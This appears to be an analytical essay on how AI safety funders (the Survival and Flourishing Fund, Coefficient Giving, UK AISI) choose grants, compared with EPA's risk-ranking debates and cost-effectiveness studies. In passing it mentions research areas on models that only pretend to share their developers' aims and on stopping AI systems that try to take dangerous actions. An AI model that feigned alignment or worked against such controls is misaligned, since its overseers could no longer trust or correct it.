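All of this depends on recommenders being able to tell good proposals from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a person or an AI model had to choose the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers would match those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. With 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it may hardly be better than guessing.

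The human figure probably overstates how well people do at ordinary grantmaking. Baig and colleagues let their researchers discuss disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only the labels the researchers were strongly confident in. Close calls, which are common near a funding bar, would presumably produce less agreement. Researchers can also agree and still fund the wrong work if they share a mistaken view of what matters.

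However, a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable used little computation and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time.

Recommenders don't necessarily have more time, however. Mowshowitz reports that the fund's 2026 round had over 200 applications and that each recommender was supposed to spend 30 hours on it. That is an average of about nine minutes per application, though recommenders only skim most of them and investigate some properly. Mowshowitz has always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, but he still felt short of time and thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications.

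The 77% score can roughly indicate how much to trust a recommender's curve. Suppose the researchers' preferences are correct, and that true values and errors are both normally distributed. The chance of putting two random proposals in the right order is then ½ + arcsin(*ρ*)/π, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the true values. A score of 77% implies a correlation of 0.75. Squaring this gives 0.56 for *α*, the weight an estimate should get in the shrinkage formula. For Fable's 60%, *α* is only about 0.1.

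A funder should therefore shrink a human judge's estimate of the gap between two proposals by nearly half, and the model's estimate by about nine-tenths. Even these reductions are too small, given how Baig and colleagues chose their labels. The S-process uses the recommenders' curves as drawn, so the recommenders have to make any reductions themselves.

### Projects nobody has proposed

Recommenders draw each curve for a specific organization. O'Brien and colleagues' experts rated access control as one of the most important areas of AI safety, but if nobody applies for money to work on it, no recommender will draw a curve for it and it will get nothing, even if its marginal value is higher than that of every project in the round. A funder who started from the stakes would be more likely to notice the gap, because they would ask what each big risk still needs.

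The fund also filters the applications it receives. In past rounds, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated had first received a *speculation grant*, an early grant approved by one of the fund's trusted advisers. Recommenders can add an application that lacks one, but they rarely do.

Turn-taking also has trouble with projects that need a minimum amount of funding. If a project needs $5 million to achieve anything, an accurate curve for it starts at zero, so the software never reaches the part of the curve where money is useful. A recommender could draw a declining curve anyway, but the project might then receive $2 million that it can't use. Separate curves also don't account for overlap between projects. If two teams plan to do the same work, funding one makes the other less valuable.

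The fund has tried to fill some of these gaps by choosing a subject first and then looking for grants. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes an Initiative Committee, set up in 2024, that makes grants without waiting for applications. The same year, a separate round gave $4.1 million to a single technology, hardware that could enforce rules on how people use AI chips. For 2026 the fund planned theme rounds of $2 million to $4 million each on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach work that earlier rounds had passed over. Each theme has its own recommenders, so none of them decides whether the last dollar for climate change would do more good in AI safety. The fund uses marginal value to allocate money within each theme, but it set the themes and their budgets beforehand.

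In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka (2026) announced a platform that opens the S-process to other funders. Habryka runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and helped develop the original software. He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around October 23, 2026 and a new round every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, was expected to add about $5 million.

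Each evaluator on the platform submits a *funding order*, which is how they would spend the money if they were the only funder. Funders can follow one or more evaluators or choose projects themselves. Funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If a funder with $10 million wants a project to have $100,000 and a funder with $5 million wants it to have $150,000, they divide the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Nobody can veto a grant, so projects with one strong supporter still have an advantage.

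Habryka dropped the speculation grant requirement, the tracks and the special treatment of matching pledges. Evaluators no longer have to look at every application, which should give them more time for the fields they know. They can also recommend organizations that never applied. This helps good projects whose leaders didn't hear about the round or didn't bother to apply, but not projects that nobody has started. People disagree about whether open rounds of this kind find grants that larger funders miss.

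Evaluators receive a fee of 2% of the value of grants made on their advice. The fee pays for work that used to strain recommenders' time, but evaluators earn nothing for advising a funder to wait for better projects.

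## Coefficient Giving's move from open calls to filling gaps

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research, has been moving away from open rounds while Habryka builds a new one. Since late 2025, its staff have spent less time reading applications and more time working out what AI safety still lacks and recruiting people to build it. This looks like a switch from marginal-tractability framing to outcome-level framing. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about thirty times as much in 2026 as the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed in 2025.

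In an open call, a funder announces which subjects it will support and ranks the proposals that arrive. In gap-filling, staff list what would have to exist for a good outcome, check who is already working on it, and try to create whatever is missing. Suppose countries will agree to limit dangerous AI only if each can check that the others are complying. If nobody applies to build the technology for checking, an open call can't fund it, however low the funder sets its bar. A gap-filling funder would write a description of the project and look for someone to run it.

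### The 2025 technical call

In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) still described its causes as important, neglected and tractable. It had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research that year, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, thought in retrospect that this spending was too slow. Senior staff had been hard to hire, earlier technical grants had achieved less than the funder hoped, and it took too long to notice that better AI models were raising the returns to this kind of work. Ranking by marginal tractability is prone to this last error because people usually estimate the effect of the next dollar from the results of past grants, and those estimates soon go out of date in a field that changes every few months.

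Focusing on stakes had not been enough either. Berger's review says that staff recognized the importance of information security early, including the need to protect model weights from theft. But in recent years no one on staff had been clearly responsible for the subject, and the funder was probably too slow to hire for it.

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research and planned to spend roughly $40 million on them over five months. Seven areas were about making models more transparent, five about attacks on models and ways to withstand them, and five about sophisticated misbehavior, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The other four covered theory, conceptual work and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Applicants began by submitting 300 words. The funder wanted applying to be easy because the call was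 partly an experiment to measure demand for funding.

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the open call helped raise its technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger explained that better models had made experimental safety work more tractable, so the field was now short of money and talent but no longer short of useful research paradigms. The funder had supported work on AI risk since 2015, so this judgment about what additional money could achieve probably explains much more of the increase than a new view of the stakes does.

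Staff chose the 21 areas before anyone applied, so the call was not purely a ranking of the proposals that came in. An excellent plan for securing model weights, for example, would not have fit any of the areas.

### Closing the governance call

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance opened in 2024 and closed on January 25, 2026. It covered technical tools for governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. At the first stage, staff looked mainly at whether a project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk and at the applicant's track record and judgment. They had no target number of grants and intended to fund everything above the program's bar, which the call did not quantify.

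The call generally discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad aims. New grantees typically started at $200,000 to $2 million a year. These are sensible rules for proposals from strangers, but they made it unlikely that the call would produce a large new institution.

Coefficient Giving said it closed the open call to free staff for "proactively identifying and addressing gaps". It expected its total giving to AI governance to keep growing in 2026 and thought it would probably open similar calls later.

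The head of the governance team had explained the thinking in December 2025, in a recruitment post called *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. The post argues that perhaps most of the activities that would make advanced AI go better have no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries, better ways for companies and countries to defuse a crisis, and technology for verifying AI treaties. The remedy is *active grantmaking*, where staff outline a project that would fill a gap, headhunt a founder, and persuade the founder to take the money and reshape the project around their own strengths. This takes much more staff time than *passive grantmaking*, where staff investigate renewals and incoming applications.

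One of the listed security gaps is software that would let an AI company run almost its entire workflow inside sealed hardware. O'Brien and colleagues' experts ranked this field, confidential computing, much higher on importance than on promise, so the gap list and the promise ranking lead to different choices of work here.

Staff still consider tractability after they have found a gap. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a listing for trainee grantmakers on the funder's technical team, lists writing up the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible gap-filling projects among their tasks. So the funder comes up with projects by starting from outcomes, then screens them with the usual three factors. If starting from outcomes matters, it is mostly because it changes which projects get screened.

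### Berger's argument against too much marginalism

In his letter, Berger wrote that the funder had historically worked in a "marginalist" mode, trying to make the last dollar in each of its funds do the same amount of good. With almost every fund's budget growing, he wanted staff to focus less on marginal trade-offs and more on ambitious goals. Many of the funder's best grants had been "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above the bar, but there was nothing to fund until staff had recruited a founder or more or less incubated the organization.

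This is consistent with the three-factor identity. A funder that counted staff time as a cost and organizations that don't exist yet as options would reach the same conclusion by marginal reasoning. Berger objects to the narrower habit of comparing only the grants already under consideration.

He also saw an advantage in this habit. A marginalist funder will back any opportunity that clears the bar, whether or not it fits the funder's own strategy, which leaves room for grantees who know their field better. A funder with a detailed plan can end up treating grantees almost like subcontractors. The history of MATS, the training program that Sempere used as his benchmark, supports this worry. The idea came from some students connected to Stanford, who were running the program as a side project when the funder gave its first $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several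 cohorts a year of around 100 fellows, and Berger counts it among the funder's most important grantees.

Berger gives both kinds of success story but doesn't say how many founder searches or student side projects failed.

### Where the money went

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September, gives figures for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together. The funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. (The $46 million and $157 million in Berger's letter cover only the technical safety team.)

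Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to automate much of the theoretical work on alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June 2026 and the grant announcement to early July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The $160 million commitment is about as large as the technical team's 200-odd grants of 2025 combined.

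The table gives the origin of each grant as far as public accounts allow.

| Grant | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | New organization; unclear who had the idea |
| Redwood Research, a technical safety lab | Over $70M for two years | Existing grantee; staff encouraged a bigger plan |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68M for three years | Renewal, more than double the previous four years' support |
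| Institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10M to start | New organization; unclear who had the idea |
| Technical safety grants in 2025 | $157M | Partly the open call |

About $138 million of the $308 million in the four named grants went to organizations the funder already supported, so it didn't need a new method to find them. The new method may still have affected how much they got, since staff now urge strong grantees to consider how they could spend more.

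The grants to Resolution and Tsimerman's institute may have been gap-filling, but there is little evidence for this. Resolution's founders had publicly launched the organization and argued for its agenda before they announced the grant, which the funder confirmed six weeks after their first conversation. Tsimerman's grant took 12 days. That speed suggests the founders arrived with a plan, although a funder that had already spotted the gap could also decide quickly. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports several past successes with active grantmaking but doesn't name them, so nobody outside the funder can work out how much of the billion dollars comes from finding gaps.

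### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, its most visible attempt so far to fill gaps. The team is looking for founders to take on "critical, basic problems that no one owns". The project's page compares AI with industries that already have institutions to catch failures, such as incident investigators in aviation and independent auditors in finance. The team is searching through a public call, talent scouts, referral bounties and direct outreach.

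Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* about Tailwind sets out three levels of funding, from $200,000 for someone still testing an idea to more than $200 million for an exceptional team. Tailwind is partly an open call, because founders can pitch a better idea than those on its list of suggested initiatives, or propose a new team inside an existing organization. The main difference from the governance call is that Tailwind is meant to fund the founding of ambitious new organizations, which was usually out of scope in the earlier call.

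### Why groups with room to spend go unfunded

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving appealed for more grantmakers on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each new hire on its AI teams would probably direct over $30 million in grants in the first year, and without the hire that money would usually go unspent for another year.

A commenter who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling. The commenter could immediately name five organizations able to absorb an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. People at the smaller fund investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups like these. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that if good grantmaking is too hard to do this way, the smaller fund is doing harm and should stop.

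A Coefficient Giving grantmaker gave several reasons why a good organization might still have a gap in its budget. The organization might want money from other funders to avoid depending on one. It might be able to spend more in ways that are net positive but fall below the funder's bar "on the current margin". It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't re-investigate every grantee every few months. Or it might be waiting in the queue.

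An organization might seek other donors even if Coefficient Giving is willing to fund it. Tarbell, which places journalists in newsrooms to cover AI, has good reason to do so because most of its money comes from one donor. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, attributes $23.1 million (89%) of the $26.0 million Tarbell has received to Coefficient Giving.

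The reply about the bar is sound marginal reasoning. Another $10 million for METR could do some good and still be a mistake if the same money would do more elsewhere. But the bar should fall as budgets grow. If returns are logarithmic and the opportunities stay the same, going from $351 million to $1 billion a year cuts the value of the next dollar by about two-thirds, so some work that was below the bar in 2025 should be above it now. The replies about queues and re-investigation differ because they concern grants that might not be made even if they clear the bar. The grantmaker didn't say how much money each reason accounts for.

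The commenter's dilemma also leaves out the possibility that quick grants are worth making but an experienced grantmaker has something better to do. Suppose a grantmaker has 400 hours and $20 million, and a dollar at the funding bar does 1 unit of good. She could investigate ten $2 million renewals that do 1.2 units per dollar. Or she could spend all her time recruiting a founder, with a 50% chance of leading to a $10 million grant that does 3 units per dollar.

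The renewals produce 24 million units of good. On average, the founder search produces 15 million and leaves $15 million unspent. If her colleagues can spend that money at the funding bar of one unit per dollar, the search produces 30 million units in total and was the better use of her time. If the money goes unspent until it is too late to matter, the total stays at 15 million and she should have done the renewals. The two choices are equally good if each leftover dollar eventually produces 0.6 units.

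Shorter timelines can therefore strengthen the case for both quick renewals and filling gaps. Coefficient Giving says that resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan. This makes leftover money less valuable, which favors the quick renewals. But the gaps also become more urgent if nobody else will fill them in time. The funder has tried to avoid the trade-off by making both kinds of grant faster. It has shortened investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. It still describes staff time as the main limit on its impact.

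### Everything else that changed

Coefficient Giving's change of method dates from the closing of its governance call, but it publishes no scores for each area, so outsiders can't separate the effect of framing from a change in its estimates. In explaining why it is spending more, it instead emphasizes that transformative AI may arrive sooner than its staff once thought and that many new donors may be coming.

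KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Coefficient Giving wants grantees that are ready to use such sums well, which gives it a reason to build big new organizations whether it ranks research by the size of outcomes or by marginal tractability.

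These changes are linked. Rapid progress in AI shortens timelines and also raises the value of AI companies. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI investments. Rapid progress could therefore leave a funder with more money, less time and a reason to change its method.

Global health provides a rough comparison, because GiveWell chooses charities by cost-effectiveness and doesn't need to find AI safety founders. Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2024. Its commitment for 2026 is $1 billion, more than eleven times as much, while its AI commitments in the broader series will have grown about sixfold. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) gives the familiar reason that the funder expects much more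 philanthropic money and wants to create opportunities that can absorb it. If the budget for evidence-backed health charities rose faster than the AI budget, gap-filling can't be the main reason the AI budget rose.

The timing supports the same conclusion. The technical team's giving more than tripled in 2025, when its main new tool was an open call. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because creating new grantees takes so much labor per dollar at first. AI giving is now on course to nearly triple, partly through very large grants to existing groups.

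The change in leadership is another possible cause. A new head took over the technical team in late 2024, and a new president took charge of all the AI work in early 2025. New leaders with different priorities might have changed the portfolio whichever ranking rule they used.

The framing could still have changed which work gets money. The best evidence would come from comparing a list of organizations that exist only because staff looked for founders with a list of applications that the closed governance call would have funded. Neither list is public, and the second may not exist. The post about founders at least shows a plausible mechanism, since staff can't fund treaty verification through an open call if nobody proposes it.

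### The UK's Alignment Project

Coefficient Giving changed its starting point and where it looks for grants at the same time, but a funder can start from outcomes and still wait for applications. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with its Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* opens with two goals: preventing AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security even when they try to, and designing systems that don't attempt such actions. It then breaks the goals into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and invites proposals. Researchers can also propose work that isn't on the list.

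UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, then shortlisted 101. Those applicants got help with their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The program has £27 million in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average grant is at most £450,000.

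Stating the goals by discipline seems to have brought in people who might not have seen themselves as safety researchers. One funded team includes economists from Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems. Another, at Stanford, is working on training methods whose results are easier to predict. Coefficient Giving's list of 21 technical areas would have made it less obvious to an economist that they could apply.

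But all five criteria apply to one proposal at a time. They don't test whether the 60 projects together cover both goals, although the moderation board may have considered this. Starting from goals broadened the pool of applicants, but if an essential question attracted no good proposal, it still went unfunded, as it would have in the Coefficient Giving calls.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and members of the team that ran the Alignment Project later founded Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, another alignment group. Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving is roughly four times the Alignment Project's whole budget. The founders argue that academics and small nonprofits will keep producing good research, but that keeping pace with AI companies also takes a critical mass of researchers working closely together with a lot of computing power. Dollar-by-dollar ranking accounts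 poorly for this kind of threshold. If they are right, sixty separate grants of a few hundred thousand pounds could each be worthwhile without creating the organization that the founders think alignment needs.

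## The US environmental agency and the rule of worst risks first

Unlike Coefficient Giving, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has publicly compared its budget with its own view of the risks. In the late 1980s its staff ranked environmental problems by how much harm each was likely to do, and found little connection between the ranking and the agency's spending. A new administrator then tried to make the budget follow the risks, which started a long argument about whether it should.

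### Seventy-five officials rank 31 problems

For EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 senior managers and staff compared 31 problems. They ranked them separately by cancer risk, other health effects, damage to ecosystems, and welfare losses such as economic damage. They often lacked data and used their professional judgment instead. They counted only *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the controls already required by law.

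GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that spending did not match the officials' ranking of risks. Contaminated waste sites, whose risk the officials thought relatively low, got far more federal money and attention than indoor air pollution and pesticides, which they thought riskier. EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the ranking.

William Reilly became administrator in 1989 and asked the agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to check the work. A committee of 39 people produced the board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), and thought the data too poor for a numbered ranking. One subcommittee sorted ecological and welfare risks into high, medium and low. Another named four health risks that had the strongest evidence for a high ranking. The table compares some of the experts' judgments with the poll results that EPA cited in 1987,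 as summarized by the newsletter RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News.

| Problem | Experts' view of the risk | Public concern |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High (1990) | Low |
| Climate change | High (1990) | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High (1990) | Medium |
| Contaminated drinking water | High (1990) | Medium |
| Oil spills | Low (1990) | Medium |
| Hazardous waste | Low (1987) | High |

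The board thought the 1987 list was badly designed. Officials had defined the problems to match existing laws and departments, so they compared pollutants with sources of pollution (oil spills) and with groups of people (workers). A problem's rank therefore depended partly on how broadly they had defined it, the danger that 80,000 Hours later warned about. The officials had also left out habitat destruction and the loss of genetic diversity, both of which the board put in its highest group.

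Residual risk can also mislead an agency that uses it to set a budget. Suppose waste sites would kill 500 people a year without a cleanup program and 50 with one. The problem looks small because the program works, and moving the money elsewhere could lead to 450 more deaths a year. *Unfinished Business* acknowledged that some problems might rank low because of the agency's own efforts.

Part of the mismatch also came from who pays. Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, pointed out that the government pays to clean up many abandoned waste sites through a program called Superfund, while for clean air it mostly writes rules and companies pay to comply. Including private spending, the country spends far more on clean air than on Superfund. EPA's budget was about $6 billion in 1991, when Americans were spending about $100 billion a year on protecting the environment. Comparing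 a risk ranking with EPA's budget alone therefore leaves out most of the spending.

### Reilly's campaign

Reilly released the board's report in a speech at the National Press Club in September 1990. *Aiming Before We Shoot* (Reilly, 1990) compared twenty years of environmental policy to the video game Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at whatever appears on the screen. Congress had passed separate laws for air, water and toxic chemicals, and nobody had asked which problem mattered most. Reilly wanted the agency to use risk as a common measure, so that it could tell "environmental heart attacks" from indigestion. He called for a national debate, and EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) gave 25 politicians, scientists and advocates space to join it.

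The board recommended two different rules, though people soon summed up the idea as "worst things first". Its first recommendation was to target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which meant comparing the risks, looking for cost-effective ways to reduce them, and choosing the best. This is close to the marginal-tractability framing. Its fifth recommendation, which fits the outcome-level framing, was that EPA should use whatever freedom it had over its budget to focus on the problems that "pose the most serious risks". EPA could spend the same dollar on different problems depending on which rule it followed.

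### Large risks and cheap reductions

Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding edited the best-known collection of arguments on the subject, *Worst Things First?* (1994). It grew out of a conference held by Resources for the Future, a research group in Washington.

One argument for addressing the worst risks first is that people face more danger than they need to when an agency spends its money on small risks while large ones remain. A public ranking also gives officials some protection against what Reilly called the "pollutant of the week". Some large risks are also irreversible. The board argued that climate change or ozone depletion might take decades to undo, so a government should treat early action as an insurance premium and pay it before the evidence is complete. A funder who waited for a well-tested, cost-effective program could act too late.

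Critics replied that you can't tell from the size of a problem how cheaply it can be reduced. Suppose air pollution kills 1,000 people a year in some city and contaminated water kills 100. The city has already made the cheap improvements to its air, so another $10 million would prevent only 5 deaths there, but the same money spent on water pipes would prevent 20. If the city followed the worst-first rule, it would spend the money on air and prevent 15 fewer deaths. The rule would be right if $10 million removed the same *share* of both risks, but here it removes 0.5% of the risk from air and 20% of the risk from water.

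The book presents three alternatives to EPA's approach, based on pollution prevention, environmental justice and innovation. Nicholas Ashford of MIT, who argued for innovation, wanted government to set priorities by looking for industries where regulation could prompt companies to develop safer technology. This gives a different list from a risk ranking, because an industry that causes moderate harm with outdated equipment may offer more room for improvement than one that causes great harm but has no foreseeable alternative. His approach also assumes that policy can change the cost of reducing a risk, which is usually treated as fixed in a cost-effectiveness table.

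Defenders answered that they had never meant a risk ranking alone to settle the budget. Reilly had said that public values and economic limits also shape priorities, and that EPA would not abandon lower-ranked programs. The board wrote that scientific understanding "should not be the sole determinant of environmental policy". On this view the ranking is one input, and costs and solutions are considered later. Richard Morgenstern, who directed EPA's Office of Policy Analysis, described a planning process in which the agency's highest officials decide which problems deserve attention and the agency then works out how to address each one.

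This reply is fair to what Reilly and the board wrote, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because the first step limits which solutions can be found in the second. A subcommittee of the board looked for solutions and came up with 60 options and sensible criteria for choosing among them, including cost, speed and likelihood of success. But it considered only 13 problems, nine of which had ranked high in 1987. It would probably have missed a very cheap way to reduce a low-ranked risk. Foundations that choose a cause first and look for projects afterwards have the same problem.

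Neither side could rely on firm estimates of scale. In 1991 Reilly reported measurements showing that the ozone layer over the United States had thinned almost twice as much as scientists had thought a few months before. EPA's new forecast of the resulting skin cancer deaths was 21 times higher than its previous one. The board had already put ozone depletion in its highest group, so its place didn't change, but an error that large could easily reorder a finer ranking.

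### Starting from solutions

Finkel later turned the critics' argument into a method. In 2011 he proposed *solution-focused risk assessment*, in which analysts begin with several possible actions and study the risks to choose among them. In the usual procedure, analysts spend years working out how bad a problem is before anyone asks what to do. Finkel argued that analysts who start with the possible actions can stop when more data would no longer change their choice.

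One of his examples is methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. In 1997 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, tightened its limit on workers' exposure. Manufacturers then began promoting an unregulated substitute, 1-bromopropane, although scientists already knew it could damage nerves. Animal tests later showed it also causes cancer. OSHA had asked how much methylene chloride a worker could safely breathe. If it had instead asked for the safest way to do the jobs that used the solvent, it would have had to compare the substitutes before companies adopted one.

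Drinking water is another example. A regulator who starts from the problem asks what concentration of each contaminant is acceptable in household water. One who starts from solutions might notice that people drink very little of the water they use. Filters on the kitchen tap could make drinking water safer than it is now, and the water for toilets and laundry could then meet a slightly looser standard.

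Starting from solutions also makes it easier to credit an action that helps with several problems. Suppose $10 million could pay for equipment that prevents 30 deaths from a city's largest risk, or for a new industrial process that prevents 15 deaths from each of three smaller risks. The process saves more lives, 45 in total, but an analyst who takes one risk at a time would miss this because each assessment would count only 15 of them.

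The method depends on having solutions to compare. It works well for solvents and water filters, which already exist, but a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce would drop off the list. Research is often most useful for those risks, so a funder who adopts the method would need to treat a promising line of research as a kind of solution and estimate its chance of success.

### Tengs and Graham's 185 ways to save lives

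Tammy Tengs and John Graham, then at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, estimated how much a country could gain by choosing life-saving measures by cost-effectiveness. They used the data behind *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), which covers 587 measures, from some that save money to others that cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. National figures existed for 185 of these, including medical treatments, safety devices and pollution controls. Tengs and Graham estimated how widely each of the 185 was in use, then imagined spending the same total on the most cost-effective ones first.

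In a summary for the think tank NCPA, Tengs reported that the 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The reallocated money would save about 1,230,000, slightly more than twice as many. In lives, the gain was about 60,200 a year. Alternatively, the country could save as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. (That is more than the whole original cost, which is possible because some of the measures save more money than they use.)

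Tengs and Graham compared actual spending with an ideal portfolio. They did not test a risk ranking, although people have often cited their result as evidence for better risk priorities. Actual spending came from a mixture of laws, doctors' habits and private choices, and *Unfinished Business* had found that EPA's share of it did not follow the largest risks. The doubling is therefore an estimate of what the country lost by ignoring cost-effectiveness, whatever it had followed instead. This estimate is probably too high, because Tengs and Graham used the same figures to choose the best measures and to count their benefits, which makes it prone to the optimizer's curse.

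Tengs's summary also includes a smaller exercise that is more relevant to the question. She took ten of the measures, kept spending at the actual $210 million a year, and applied four rules.

| Rule | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Actual spending | 7,645 |
| Largest total effect first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest program first | 8,367 |
| Most people affected first | 8,999 |
| Most cost-effective first | 9,325 |

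Funding the largest effects first saves about 10% fewer years than the best rule, and funding whatever affects the most people saves 3.5% fewer. These gaps look small mainly because every rule fully funds advice to pregnant smokers, which alone saves 6,568 years. Among the other nine measures, the gaps are about 35% and 12%.

Most of the loss from funding the largest effects first comes from leaving one measure unfunded, the screening of black newborns for sickle cell anemia. Heart transplants could save 2,915 years of life and screening could save 961, so transplants come first and use up the money. But full screening costs only about $227,000 a year. Transplants cost $158,000 per year of life saved, so moving $227,000 from transplants to screening would lose less than two years of life and gain 961. Tengs chose the ten measures as an illustration, so the percentages don't apply to other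 budgets. She also ranked measures by the size of their effects, whereas EPA had ranked problems.

### Criticism of the data

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the 90 environmental measures among the 185 and found that EPA had never implemented 79 of them. Many were bans on asbestos products that a court had struck down or that EPA had never issued. Tengs said the study had assumed zero use for only 20 of the 185 measures. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 controls that no agency required as at least partly in use. If companies weren't paying for those controls, the study reallocated money that no one was spending.

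Some measures also appeared more than once. Radiation controls at one type of phosphorus plant were on the list five times, and two estimates for arsenic controls at glass plants put the cost of saving a year of life at $2.3 million and $51 million. The study left out illnesses that don't kill and any damage to ecosystems. It also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year gained 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. This makes pollution controls in particular look less cost-effective, because many prevent cancers that would appear decades later.

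Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, defended the finding that moving resources to more cost-effective measures would save more lives for the same money. She explained the 59 controls by saying that experts had reported some voluntary use. But companies seldom volunteer for controls that cost millions of dollars per year of life saved. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, complained that neither researcher had disclosed the rates they assumed for each measure.

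Without those rates, nobody can recalculate the 60,200 figure. Most of the extra lives would have been saved through medicine and injury prevention, where the criticism is weaker, but some of the money to save them may have come from the imaginary pollution controls. The general finding that costs per year of life vary enormously would hold even after a large correction, though the exact doubling might not. Heinzerling also found that reallocating regulatory resources within EPA would have produced less than 2% of the total gain. So even if the study's numbers are right, they give little support to the idea that better priorities inside the agency would have saved tens of thousands of lives.

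### EPA's research budget

People had the same argument about EPA's research office, which is a closer comparison with AI safety because it produces knowledge. In *Not by Risk Alone* (1992), Shifrin described proposals in Congress to divide the research budget by a ranking of risks. At the time, EPA funded research through separate sections of separate laws, and nobody compared all the programs at once. Shifrin thought a risk ranking would improve on this but worried that it would crowd out other questions, including which method of reducing a risk works best.

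A ranking also doesn't ensure that a program gets enough money to be useful. Officials routinely called pollution prevention a top priority, yet the 1991 request for research on it was $11.3 million, less than the cost of cleaning up one failed recycling plant. "You can't get much research for $11 million," an official from Congress's technology office told a hearing. Cutting every program by the same percentage, as Congress sometimes did late in the budget process, could leave several too small to produce anything.

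In *Building a Foundation for Sound Environmental Decisions* (1997), the National Research Council supported ranking research by risk as the most defensible method, but acknowledged that experts had no agreed way to compare different risks. It applied the method only to *problem-driven research*, which helps the EPA deal with a known problem. The council wanted the agency to protect a separate budget for *core research*, such as work on basic processes and measurement tools, because nobody can predict which future problems that work will help with.

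For problem-driven research, the council favored five criteria: how soon a problem will arrive and how fast it can be reversed, whether others have neglected it, how widespread it is, how severe it is, and how likely it is. The second criterion resembles neglectedness, and the last three make up scale. None measures how much a research project would achieve, though the council wanted EPA to get "the biggest return on its research investment".

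The value of research depends on which decisions it could improve, and some of the most expensive decisions concern small risks. The council cited an estimate that cleaning up the country's major hazardous waste sites would cost between $500 billion and $1 trillion over 30 years. EPA's experts had ranked those sites as a relatively low risk, so a research budget based on risk would give them little. But a study that showed how to avoid 1% of the cleanup cost without harming anyone would save $5 billion to $10 billion.

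### Did the money move?

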